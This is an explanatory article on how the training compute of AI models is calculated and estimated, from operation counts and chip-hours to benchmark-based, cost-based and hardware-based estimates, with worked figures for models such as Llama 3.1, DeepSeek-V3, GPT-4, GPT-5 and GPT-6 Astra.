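| 6 × parameters × tokens (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours (millions) | 2.664 | 30.84 |
| Measured speed per chip (teraFLOP/s) | 385 | 400 |
| Chip time × measured speed (FLOP) | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Difference | 12% | 17% |

For Llama, the chip-time estimate ranges from 4.2 to 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on which of Meta's three measured speeds is used. Attention explains part of the 17 per cent gap between the chip-time estimate and the operation count. Using Nvidia's figure of 2,651 billion FLOP per token, which includes attention, raises the operation count to 4.1 × 10²⁵. The final training on long texts may explain more of the gap. Meta describes it as following the stage with 15.6 trillion tokens, and if its 800 billion tokens are not included in that total, they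 would add between 0.2 and 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The chip-hour count could also be too high. If it includes time lost to interruptions, the chip-time estimate falls to as little as 4.0 × 10²⁵. It may also include the later training that turned the model into an assistant, whose data isn't counted in the 15.6 trillion tokens. Together these explanations more than account for the gap, but Meta's figures don't show how much each one contributed.

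A gap of 17 per cent is small for this kind of estimate, since even the highest of Epoch AI's three confidence grades allows an error of up to a factor of three in either direction. The two calculations also give similar lengths for the run. If Meta had used all 16,384 chips throughout, the run would have taken 78 days based on 30.84 million chip-hours, or 67 days based on 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the measured speed.

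### When the number format is unknown

The chip-time formula depends on the number format the developer uses, but the operation count does not. A GB200 chip's peak speed is four times as high with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so someone who knows the chips and the dates but not the format could be wrong by a factor of four.

In practice a shorter format raises the speed by less than the peak suggests. Nvidia timed the training of Llama 3.1 405B in both formats on clusters of H100s:

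| | 576 chips, 16-bit | 576 chips, 8-bit | 2,304 chips, 16-bit | 2,304 chips, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per training step | 17.20 | 11.24 | 17.62 | 12.35 |
| Utilisation | 56% | 43% | 54% | 39% |
| Days to train on a trillion tokens | 96 | 63 | 25 | 17 |

On 576 chips, switching to 8 bits made training 1.5 times as fast, although the chips' peak speed doubled. Utilisation fell because memory and communication did not speed up along with the arithmetic. The tests ran for only 50 steps on artificial data, which may be why the 16-bit utilisation is well above the 38 to 43 per cent that Meta achieved with the same model on many more chips.

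The utilisation and peak speed used to estimate a run's compute have to refer to the same number format. When training DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek performed most matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers but kept attention and several other sensitive steps at higher precision, so the run has no single correct peak. Zhao and colleagues report its utilisation as 39 per cent of the 16-bit peak. Combining that figure with the H800's 8-bit peak would give 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the right answer.

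Older and smaller models have the same problem. MedBERT, a medical model, was trained for a week on a single V100, but its developers did not report the precision or whether they used the chip's tensor cores. Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of four. Its database also counts every operation equally, whatever the format, so a model trained with 4-bit operations would be listed with the same training compute as one trained with an equal number of 16-bit operations.

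### Reinforcement learning and generated text

The factor of 6 applies when the training text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model first writes its own attempts. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, which is about two operations per active parameter. If the developer then trains on that token once, the total is 2 + 6 = 8 operations per active parameter instead of 6.

Training takes much more compute when the developer discards most of the model's attempts. For Llama 3, Meta used a method that was simpler than reinforcement learning but also discarded most attempts. For each prompt, the model typically wrote between 10 and 30 answers, and a second model picked the best one for further training. With 20 answers of equal length, each token kept would require 20 × 2 + 6 = 46 operations per parameter, almost eight times the 6 given by the rule. Running the second model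 would require additional compute.

The chip-time formula does capture this work if the chip-hours include the chips that generate text, but it is hard to choose a utilisation. Chips generating text mostly wait for data from memory, so their utilisation is usually far below that of ordinary training, and assuming 40 per cent for the whole run would overestimate the total. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generation "a critical bottleneck" for reinforcement learning because the method needs so many samples.

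Post-training, everything after the model has learned to predict text and handle long documents, took only 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2 per cent. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Developers then found ways to get useful results from much larger amounts of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites one estimate that reinforcement learning compute was growing tenfold every four months, but did not expect that pace to last much more than a year.

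For a recent model, 6 × parameters × pre-training tokens gives only a lower bound on its training compute. A full estimate would also require the number of tokens generated, the share used for training, and the size of any grading model.

### What belongs in the total

Even a developer with perfect records has to decide where a training run begins and ends. For example, a model's training text may come from another model. Generating a trillion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B would take 2 × (405 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a quarter of the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V3. If a developer trained a new model on that text, the formula 6 × parameters × tokens would leave out this compute, because it covers only the training of the new model.

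It is less clear whether the total should also include the training of the model that wrote the text, and Epoch AI leaves the question open. Meta, for example, used the 405B model to improve the smaller Llama models during post-training. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, took 1.46 million H100-hours to train. Adding the 30.84 million hours spent on the 405B model would make the 8B model's total 22 times as high. Adding them to every model that benefited would count the same chip-hours several times.

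Distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another, raises the same issue. DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills to DeepSeek-V3 from a model in its R1 series, but DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million chip-hours covers only the official training of DeepSeek-V3. The post-training took little compute partly because of work done on the R1 model, and the total excludes that work.

A developer can also keep training the same base model and release each version under a new name. DeepSeek released an updated version of its V3 model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, in March 2025. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives its training as 2.788 million chip-hours, but DeepSeek had published that figure for the original model three months before the update, so it can't include any training done in between. Using the first version's figure for every model in a family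 leaves out all the later training.

Epoch AI includes the base model's pre-training in each model's total and records later fine-tuning separately. This is sensible for describing a single model, but adding up the totals for a family of models would count the shared base once for every version. The European Union needed its own counting rules because some legal duties depend on a model's training compute.

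Failed and abandoned work is the last large item. If a run goes wrong and the developer returns to an earlier saved copy, the chips process some tokens twice, but the published token count normally counts them only once. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier copy while training DeepSeek-V3. An abandonedattempt appears in neither calculation unless the developer chooses to include its chip-hours.

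The same goes for experiments, which DeepSeek expressly excludes from its total. Its report nevertheless contains enough to estimate the cost of one. To test whether predicting two tokens at a time improved the model, DeepSeek compared two pairs of smaller models:

| | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | FLOP for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller pair | 2.4 | 1.33 | 1.9 × 10²² |
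| Larger pair | 20.9 | 0.54 | 6.8 × 10²² |

Training the four models to test a single design choice took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 5 per cent of the compute used in the final pre-training run. DeepSeek also used smaller models to test 8-bit training and its method of balancing the load between experts.

A large developer can use more compute on experiments than on the final training runs of the models it releases. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. The total compute used to develop a model can therefore rise while the compute for its final training run falls. Epoch AI thinks this probably happened with GPT-5, whose final run likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's even as OpenAI's overall spending on research computing grew.

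## Estimating training compute when developers publish nothing

Counting operations or chip time requires numbers that leading developers usually keep secret. Our World in Data wrote in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 models Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Outsiders estimate the missing figures from a model's test scores, its developer's remarks about cost, the price of using it, and the number of chips the developer had.

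### Working backwards from test scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on standard tests (benchmarks), so Epoch AI uses a model's scores to estimate its undisclosed training compute. It first collects scores for models with known training compute on benchmarks such as MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model being estimated. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks, so one unusual score has little effect.

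The curve flattens at the bottom because the weakest models can only guess, and at the top because no model can score above 100 per cent. A standard curve with this shape is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(x − b)))

Here p is the score, rescaled so that guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 1. Compute enters as x, its power of ten (25 for 10²⁵ FLOP), while a sets the steepness and b the midpoint. Solving for x gives the estimate:

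x = b + (1 ÷ a) × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The estimate is most precise near the middle of the curve. With an illustrative steepness of 2, a rise in p from 0.50 to 0.55 implies 1.3 times as much compute, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 implies 2.4 times as much. Small differences in score therefore change the estimate far more when a model is close to the maximum score.

Developers also learn to get higher scores from the same compute, so Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It expected the models whose compute it wanted to estimate, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to be more efficient than Llama 3.

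To check the method, Epoch AI removed models with known training compute from the data and estimated their compute from the rest. It did this one model at a time, and once with the whole Llama 3 family. For Alibaba's Qwen-2, the estimate was 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the true figure was 3.0 × 10²⁴. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁴, more than four times the true 1.0 × 10²⁴. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0.

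The test is small, with seven published estimates for six models, and five of the estimates are too high. The results also depend on which other models are in the data. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with only that model removed and 4.6 × 10²⁵ with its whole family removed. Its training compute, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was the largest in the test. The highest estimate in the database, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra according to Our World in Data, is 25 times as high, so the test shows little about the method's error at the current frontier.

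Researchers can't use these estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because the estimates are calculated from an assumed relationship between the two. Epoch AI labels these estimates in its database so that users can filter them out.

Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so the comparison is cruder. Meta reported using slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP to train Movie Gen. Users preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Movie Gen's, and both companies had more computing power than Meta's training run required. Epoch AI therefore concluded that Sora and Veo 2 probably each took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

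### Reasoning models and rising efficiency

The benchmark method fails for reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. They learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which can raise scores by a different amount per FLOP than pre-training does. Writing out the steps also uses extra compute when the model answers, which raises scores without adding to training compute.

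OpenAI's models show how large the effect can be. Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) compares capability with pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. The figures here come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article. GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss than all three but scores 137, below o1 and o3.

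The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A curve that estimates training compute from scores would therefore overestimate the compute used for reasoning models if it were fitted to the older kind. For this reason, Epoch AI gives no specific estimate for o1 and o3. It says only that they probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, because OpenAI likely built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

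Rising efficiency causes a similar error in estimates for ordinary models. A new model may match an old one's score with much less compute, in which case a curve fitted to old models will overestimate the new model's compute. Epoch AI therefore declined to use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models Epoch was estimating.

The error could be very large. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOP. Magic compared how well the models predicted unseen text, but if the ratio also held for benchmark scores, a curve fitted to models like DeepSeek's would overestimate the compute of Magic's model by a factor of about 50. Fitting the curve to newer models would reduce the error, but few leading developers have recent models with known compute.

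### Remarks about cost

An executive's remark about money can replace the missing chip-hours. Dividing the cost of a run by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, and the usual formula then gives the compute. For example, $30 million buys 15 million H100-hours at an assumed $2 an hour. At 40 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak:

(15 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

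Epoch AI estimated that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on comments from Anthropic suggesting that it cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". The ninefold range is reasonable because "a few" could mean two or five, the price of a chip-hour depends on whether the developer rents or owns its chips, and the total may or may not include reinforcement learning and failed runs.

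Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more specific about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He gave a similar cost and said that no larger or more expensive model was used in its training, so the total doesn't leave out the cost of an expensive teacher model. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that model, which is based on benchmark scores, is consistent with a cost in the tens of millions of dollars.

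Developers sometimes compare their compute with a competitor's instead. Inflection, an American AI company, said its Inflection-2.5 model used 40 per cent of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which would make Inflection-2.5's total 8.4 × 10²⁴. But Inflection had reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ for its previous model, which performed worse on a range of benchmarks, so Epoch AI raised its estimate for Inflection-2.5 to the same figure. OpenAI has never confirmed the GPT-4 figure, and any error in it would carry over into an estimate based on the 40 per cent comparison.

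### Prices and speed

The price of using a model gives a rough idea of its size. Each active parameter adds to the computation needed to produce a token, so a developer that charges enough to cover its costs must charge more for a larger model. An outsider can assume a profit margin, estimate the cost per token, and work out how many active parameters would account for that cost.

Getting from size to training compute requires another assumption, the number of training tokens per active parameter. If N is the number of active parameters and r is that ratio, the number of tokens is r × N, and the rule from the previous section becomes:

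training compute ≈ 6 × N × (r × N) = 6 × r × N²

Because N is squared, an estimate of size that is twice too high makes the compute four times too high.

The ratio of training tokens to parameters is also hard to guess. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that developers used to choose the model size that would reach a given capability with the least training compute. Once serving users became a large part of the cost, developers could save money by training smaller models on more tokens. Meta kept 70 billion parameters from Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B but increased the training data from 2 trillion tokens to 15 trillion, so training compute rose more than sevenfold.

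The cost per token is uncertain too. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, bases his cost estimates on long-term rental prices, but notes in *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain as Opus 4.0* that chips a company owns could be 1.5 times cheaper. A developer may also sell at a loss to win customers, or charge far more than its costs because it has no close competitor.

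The speed at which a model generates text limits how many active parameters it can have. To generate each token for a single user, the chips have to read the active parameters from memory. For a model with 400 billion active parameters at 8 bits each, that means reading 400 gigabytes. A rack of 72 GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes per second in total, so it can read those parameters at most 1,440 times per second.

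A service that runs faster than this limit probably uses a smaller model, a shorter number format or more chips. It may also use software that guesses several tokens ahead and checks them in one reading of the model's weights. Slow output is weak evidence of a large model, since the developer may be sharing the chips among many users to save money.

### The developer's chips

Knowing which chips a developer had narrows the range further. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of xAI's Grok-2 and Grok-3 from training times, available hardware, and statements by the company and Elon Musk. For GPT-4.1, it had only the model's strong performance and the growth in OpenAI's hardware, so it concluded that training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP but gave no specific estimate.

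Even a published chip count leaves a wide range of possible training compute if the length of the run and the number format are unknown. If OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 GB200 chips for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the total would be 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 16-bit arithmetic and 1.7 × 10²⁷ with 8-bit. A 50-day run would halve both totals.

Estimates based on available chips can differ greatly from estimates based on benchmark scores. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-4o with the compute available to it in late 2023 and early 2024, about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate from benchmark scores is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth as much.

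A developer's total resources are an even weaker guide, because so much goes to experiments and serving. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At the price and utilisation assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million. One quarter's spending could pay for about 70 such runs, so it sets an upper limit far above the plausible cost of training any single model.

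### Epoch AI's confidence grades

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three grades. Each grade corresponds to a 90 per cent confidence interval, so about one true value in ten should fall outside the stated range.

| Grade | Range around the estimate | Range for an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ | Chips and training time reported, utilisation assumed |
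| Likely | 10 times either way | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ | Several details missing, such as the number format |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.1 × 10²⁷ | Chips and training time both estimated |

The top of a Speculative range is almost a thousand times the bottom. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of this grade because the estimate depends on secondhand reports about the model's hardware and training time. Each model gets a single grade for its compute, parameter count and amount of training data, based on the least certain of the three. A model with well-documented compute can therefore have a low grade if its parameter count is a guess.

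Epoch AI's separate list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP uses the labels "high-precision", "low-precision" and "speculative". GPT-4 is low-precision there, so "speculative" on that list doesn't necessarily mean a factor of 31.

### Anthropic's 10²⁶ statement

Some of these guesses became testable on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people generally overestimate the compute needed to train Claude. He said most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

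*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, quotes the original wording. McCandlish was referring to "the Claude models we released this year" and specified that the majority below the limit included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Kaplan's article, published the same day, made the same point and added that "in many cases they used considerably less." backslashN also links to a clarification on X that the totals include reinforcement learning, and worries about what the figures mean for proposed agreements to limit compute.

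Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the Opus 4 models released in 2026 are among those below the limit, his guess was at least three times too high. A threefold error would be within the range of Epoch AI's Likely grade.

Replying to backslashN, he revised several assumptions at once. He reduced the model from 650 billion active parameters to 450 billion, and the training data from 120 tokens per active parameter to 60:

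6 × 120 × (650 × 10⁹)² ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

6 × 60 × (450 × 10⁹)² ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

He halved his chip estimate, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. He also now assumes training used a 16-bit number format instead of an 8-bit one, which accounts for the rest of the fourfold reduction because an H100 performs half as many 16-bit operations per second.

To fit the smaller model to the price Anthropic charges, Nesov lowered his assumed utilisation of the chips serving Opus from 60 to 70 per cent to about 40 per cent. The cost of a token is roughly proportional to active parameters divided by utilisation, which gives 1,000 billion for 650 billion parameters at 65 per cent and 1,125 billion for 450 billion at 40 per cent. Both sets of assumptions therefore fit nearly the same price, although one implies four times as much training compute as the other. The new figures satisfy Anthropic's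 limit, but many other combinations would too.

Nesov also pointed out that the statement doesn't specify the type of FLOP. Epoch AI counts every operation equally, which gives a different total from converting 8-bit operations into a smaller number of 16-bit ones.

McCandlish explains the low compute by saying that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, not just more compute. IT之家 reports that Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than other developers, although it cannot see their data. If it does, curves fitted to other companies' models will tend to overestimate Claude's training compute.

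The word "most" allows exceptions, and the largest models are the most likely ones. Nesov, replying to backslashN, considers the statement consistent with Mythos and Fable exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below the limit, and possibly Opus 5.0 too. The statement is about models released in 2026, so it does not directly cover Opus 4.5, which came out in late 2025. It also does not cover the unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally.

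Anthropic's statement doesn't contradict Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, which is also a 2025 model. Epoch AI calls the figure speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. It reasoned that Opus 4 was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and might have used about as much compute as GPT-4.5 or Grok-3.

The statement could still indirectly put an upper limit on Opus 4's pre-training compute. Nesov guessed in *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain as Opus 4.0* that Opus 4.8 and Opus 4 share their pre-training. If he is right and Opus 4.8 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, Opus 4's pre-training must also have used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

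## Published figures for individual models

OpenAI published enough about GPT-3 in 2020 for anyone to calculate its training compute. The model has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The EA Crux Project's wiki page *Compute & Hardware* lists about the same total. OpenAI has not published these two numbers for any of its later flagship models.

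The table below compares GPT-3 with later models. Some figures come from developers, and others from executives, suppliers, a leak or outside estimates. A dash means that the table lacks a figure, not necessarily that the developer kept it secret.

| Model | Released | Chips | Length of run | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | – | – | 3 × 10²³ | Developer's parameter and token counts |
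| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 25,000 A100s | 90 to 100 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Leak for chips and time; estimate for compute |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | Google TPUs | – | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Estimate from hardware details and benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | up to 16,384 H100s | 30.8 million chip-hours | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Developer's figures |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 57 days | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Developer's figures; compute from parameters and tokens |
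| Grok 3 | February 2025 | – | – | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Estimate from hardware, training time and company statements |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | – | – | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Estimate from benchmark scores |
| Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 8,192 Huawei Ascends | – | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Estimate from parameters and tokens |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | – | – | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Developer's parameter and token counts |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | – | – | 5 × 10²⁶ | Estimate |
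| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | H800s | – | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Developer's parameter and token counts |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | – | – | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Developer's parameter and token counts |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | – | – | probably less than GPT-4.5 | Estimate, without a figure |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | GB200s | – | – | Supplier's statement |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | more than 100,000 Grace Blackwells | – | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | Executives' and supplier's statements for chips; estimate for compute |

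Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP shows how uneven the evidence is. The list has 33 models, and Epoch AI labelled nine of the estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. None of the high-precision estimates is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Eight of the speculative entries, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no number, only a judgement that the model probably exceeded the threshold. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were below the threshold but could not rule out that they exceeded it.

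For several recent OpenAI models, the type of chip is public but the number is not. Nvidia advertises that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on GB200 racks. Lockwood (2026) reports in *GTC 2026 recap* that OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 partly on GB200s and GPT-5.3-Codex entirely on them. Those models came out in December 2025 and February 2026, more than a year after Microsoft first had a GB200 rack running. An outsider who assumes a developer used the newest chip on the market can therefore pick the wrong generation, which matters because a GB200 has 2.5 times the peak 16-bit speed of an H100.

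### GPT-4

OpenAI has never given an official figure for GPT-4's chips or training compute. The numbers in circulation come from a leak that SemiAnalysis published in 2023. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* repeats them: about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 teraFLOP/s, a 95-day run without any waiting would come to:

25,000 × (95 × 86,400) × (312 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

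Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 33 per cent of that, which implies utilisation near the bottom of the usual range of 30 to 50 per cent. A training run of 90 to 100 days at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation would take 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the leak is accurate, the estimate can't be far wrong. Epoch AI still grades it Speculative because its sources are secondhand. The low end of the range for that grade is only about twice GPT-3's training compute.

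An error in the GPT-4 figure would affect other estimates that use the model as a yardstick. Epoch AI supports its figure for Claude 3 Opus partly by noting that the model used about as much compute as GPT-4. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month, or about 70 in the time OpenAI took to do one.

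### Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5

xAI's Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its estimate, 4.6 × 10²⁶, is equivalent to 100,000 H100s running for 135 days at 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Unusually for a model this large, the estimate has the high-precision label, because xAI and Elon Musk talked openly about the cluster.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This differs from the estimate for Grok 3 by less than a tenth, well within the likely error of either. Epoch AI's 2025 article on GPT-5 also puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million, which would buy 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilisation. That is reasonably close to the compute estimate. The agreement would be a useful check if the cost came from xAI's accounts, but Epoch AI may well have calculated it from the same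 information about the cluster.

Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 are harder to reconcile. The estimate in the table, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is based on benchmark scores, and that much compute would cost about $90 million at the same price and utilisation. The article on GPT-5, published a few months later, uses about $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pre-training, enough for 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A footnote puts the model's cost slightly below Grok 4's, which would allow up to 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The true figure could therefore be more than five times the one in the table. The higher figures are more plausible because GPT-4.5 was a very large model with disappointing benchmark scores, so an estimate based on those scores would be too low.

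### Why GPT-5 used less

Until GPT-5, each whole-numbered GPT model used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. By the estimates above, GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Transformer calculates that a GPT-5 that continued the trend would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training. That would have taken almost ten months on 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, and the article gives the shortage of chips as one reason OpenAI didn't attempt it.

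Epoch AI thinks the main reason was that post-training had become a better use of money. With the methods behind reasoning models, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and post-training was so small that tripling it cost little. Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers:

| | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
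| Older approach, at GPT-4.5's scale | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning methods, similar performance | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data. It varies between benchmarks and applies only to the final run.

On these numbers, OpenAI could match GPT-4.5 with less compute. It could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself and presumably got a still better model, but Epoch AI argues that it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs many trial runs, which take longer on a larger model, and it needs tasks with reliable graders, which people have to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's much smaller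 Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

OpenAI has not confirmed any of this. Epoch AI says GPT-4.5 very likely used more compute than GPT-5, but gives no figure for GPT-5. Using projections reported in the press, it estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI's supply of chips was therefore growing, and the final run was smaller because of how OpenAI chose to use them.

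Epoch AI also predicted in that article that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training could not keep growing so quickly once it made up a large share of the total, and because OpenAI was about to get many more chips. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 15 times the benchmark-based figure for GPT-4.5 and about 2.6 times the highest cost-based figure.

### Open-weight models

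Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually publish the parameter and token counts. Their training compute is therefore much easier to calculate, even when the number of chips is missing. Three Chinese models from 2025 are good examples:

| | Developer | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | 6 × parameters × tokens (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 22 | 36 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
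| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | 32 | 23 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |

All three are mixtures of experts, like DeepSeek-V3. Each of the four models used between a seventh and a quarter of GPT-4's estimated compute. A cluster of 2,048 H800s working at the rate it did for DeepSeek-V3 could complete any of these training runs in roughly seven to twelve weeks. The totals leave out reinforcement learning, so they are lower bounds.

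Huawei's Pangu Ultra took more compute, 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because it is a dense model with 135 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth would have taken even more. Epoch AI preliminarily estimated its training compute at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2025, while Meta was still training it.

Zhipu's models also illustrate the difficulty of estimating training compute when the counts are missing. For GLM-4-Plus, released in 2024, Epoch AI had to rely on benchmark scores and estimated 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eight times the total for the newer GLM-4.5. Zhipu may have cut its training compute that sharply by switching designs, but it seems at least as likely that the estimate for the older model is too high.

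### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's disclosure about Astra is unusual because it includes a chip count. The company gave the count around the launch on 3 September 2026, in a statement reported by Axios that also called the training run its largest ever, and again in Greg Brockman's interview with Stratechery. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026, in Chinese) reports that Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research, said at a briefing before the launch that OpenAI had used the chips for pre-training.

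Jensen Huang posted the figure "~100K+" three days after the launch. He had reasons to advertise a large number, since Nvidia sells the chips and, according to The Next Web, invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026. But OpenAI had already given the figure, and Huang added the type of chip. His number almost certainly meant chips rather than racks, because Brockman and Clark both spoke of GPUs. OpenAI also benefits from an impressive number, but its statements at least come from the company that ran the cluster.

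None of these statements gives the length of the run. Epoch AI's estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP makes it possible to solve for the time. With 100,000 GB200 chips, a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and 40 per cent utilisation:

(9.4 × 10²⁶) ÷ (100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 9.4 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 109 days

Other assumptions change the answer considerably:

| Utilisation | Days in 16-bit arithmetic | Days in 8-bit arithmetic |
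|---|---|---|
| 30% | 145 | 73 |
| 40% | 109 | 54 |
| 50% | 87 | 44 |

"More than 100,000" is also a minimum. With 120,000 chips, the 109 days would fall to 91. If OpenAI was counting dies, and each package holds two, the 109 days would rise to 218.

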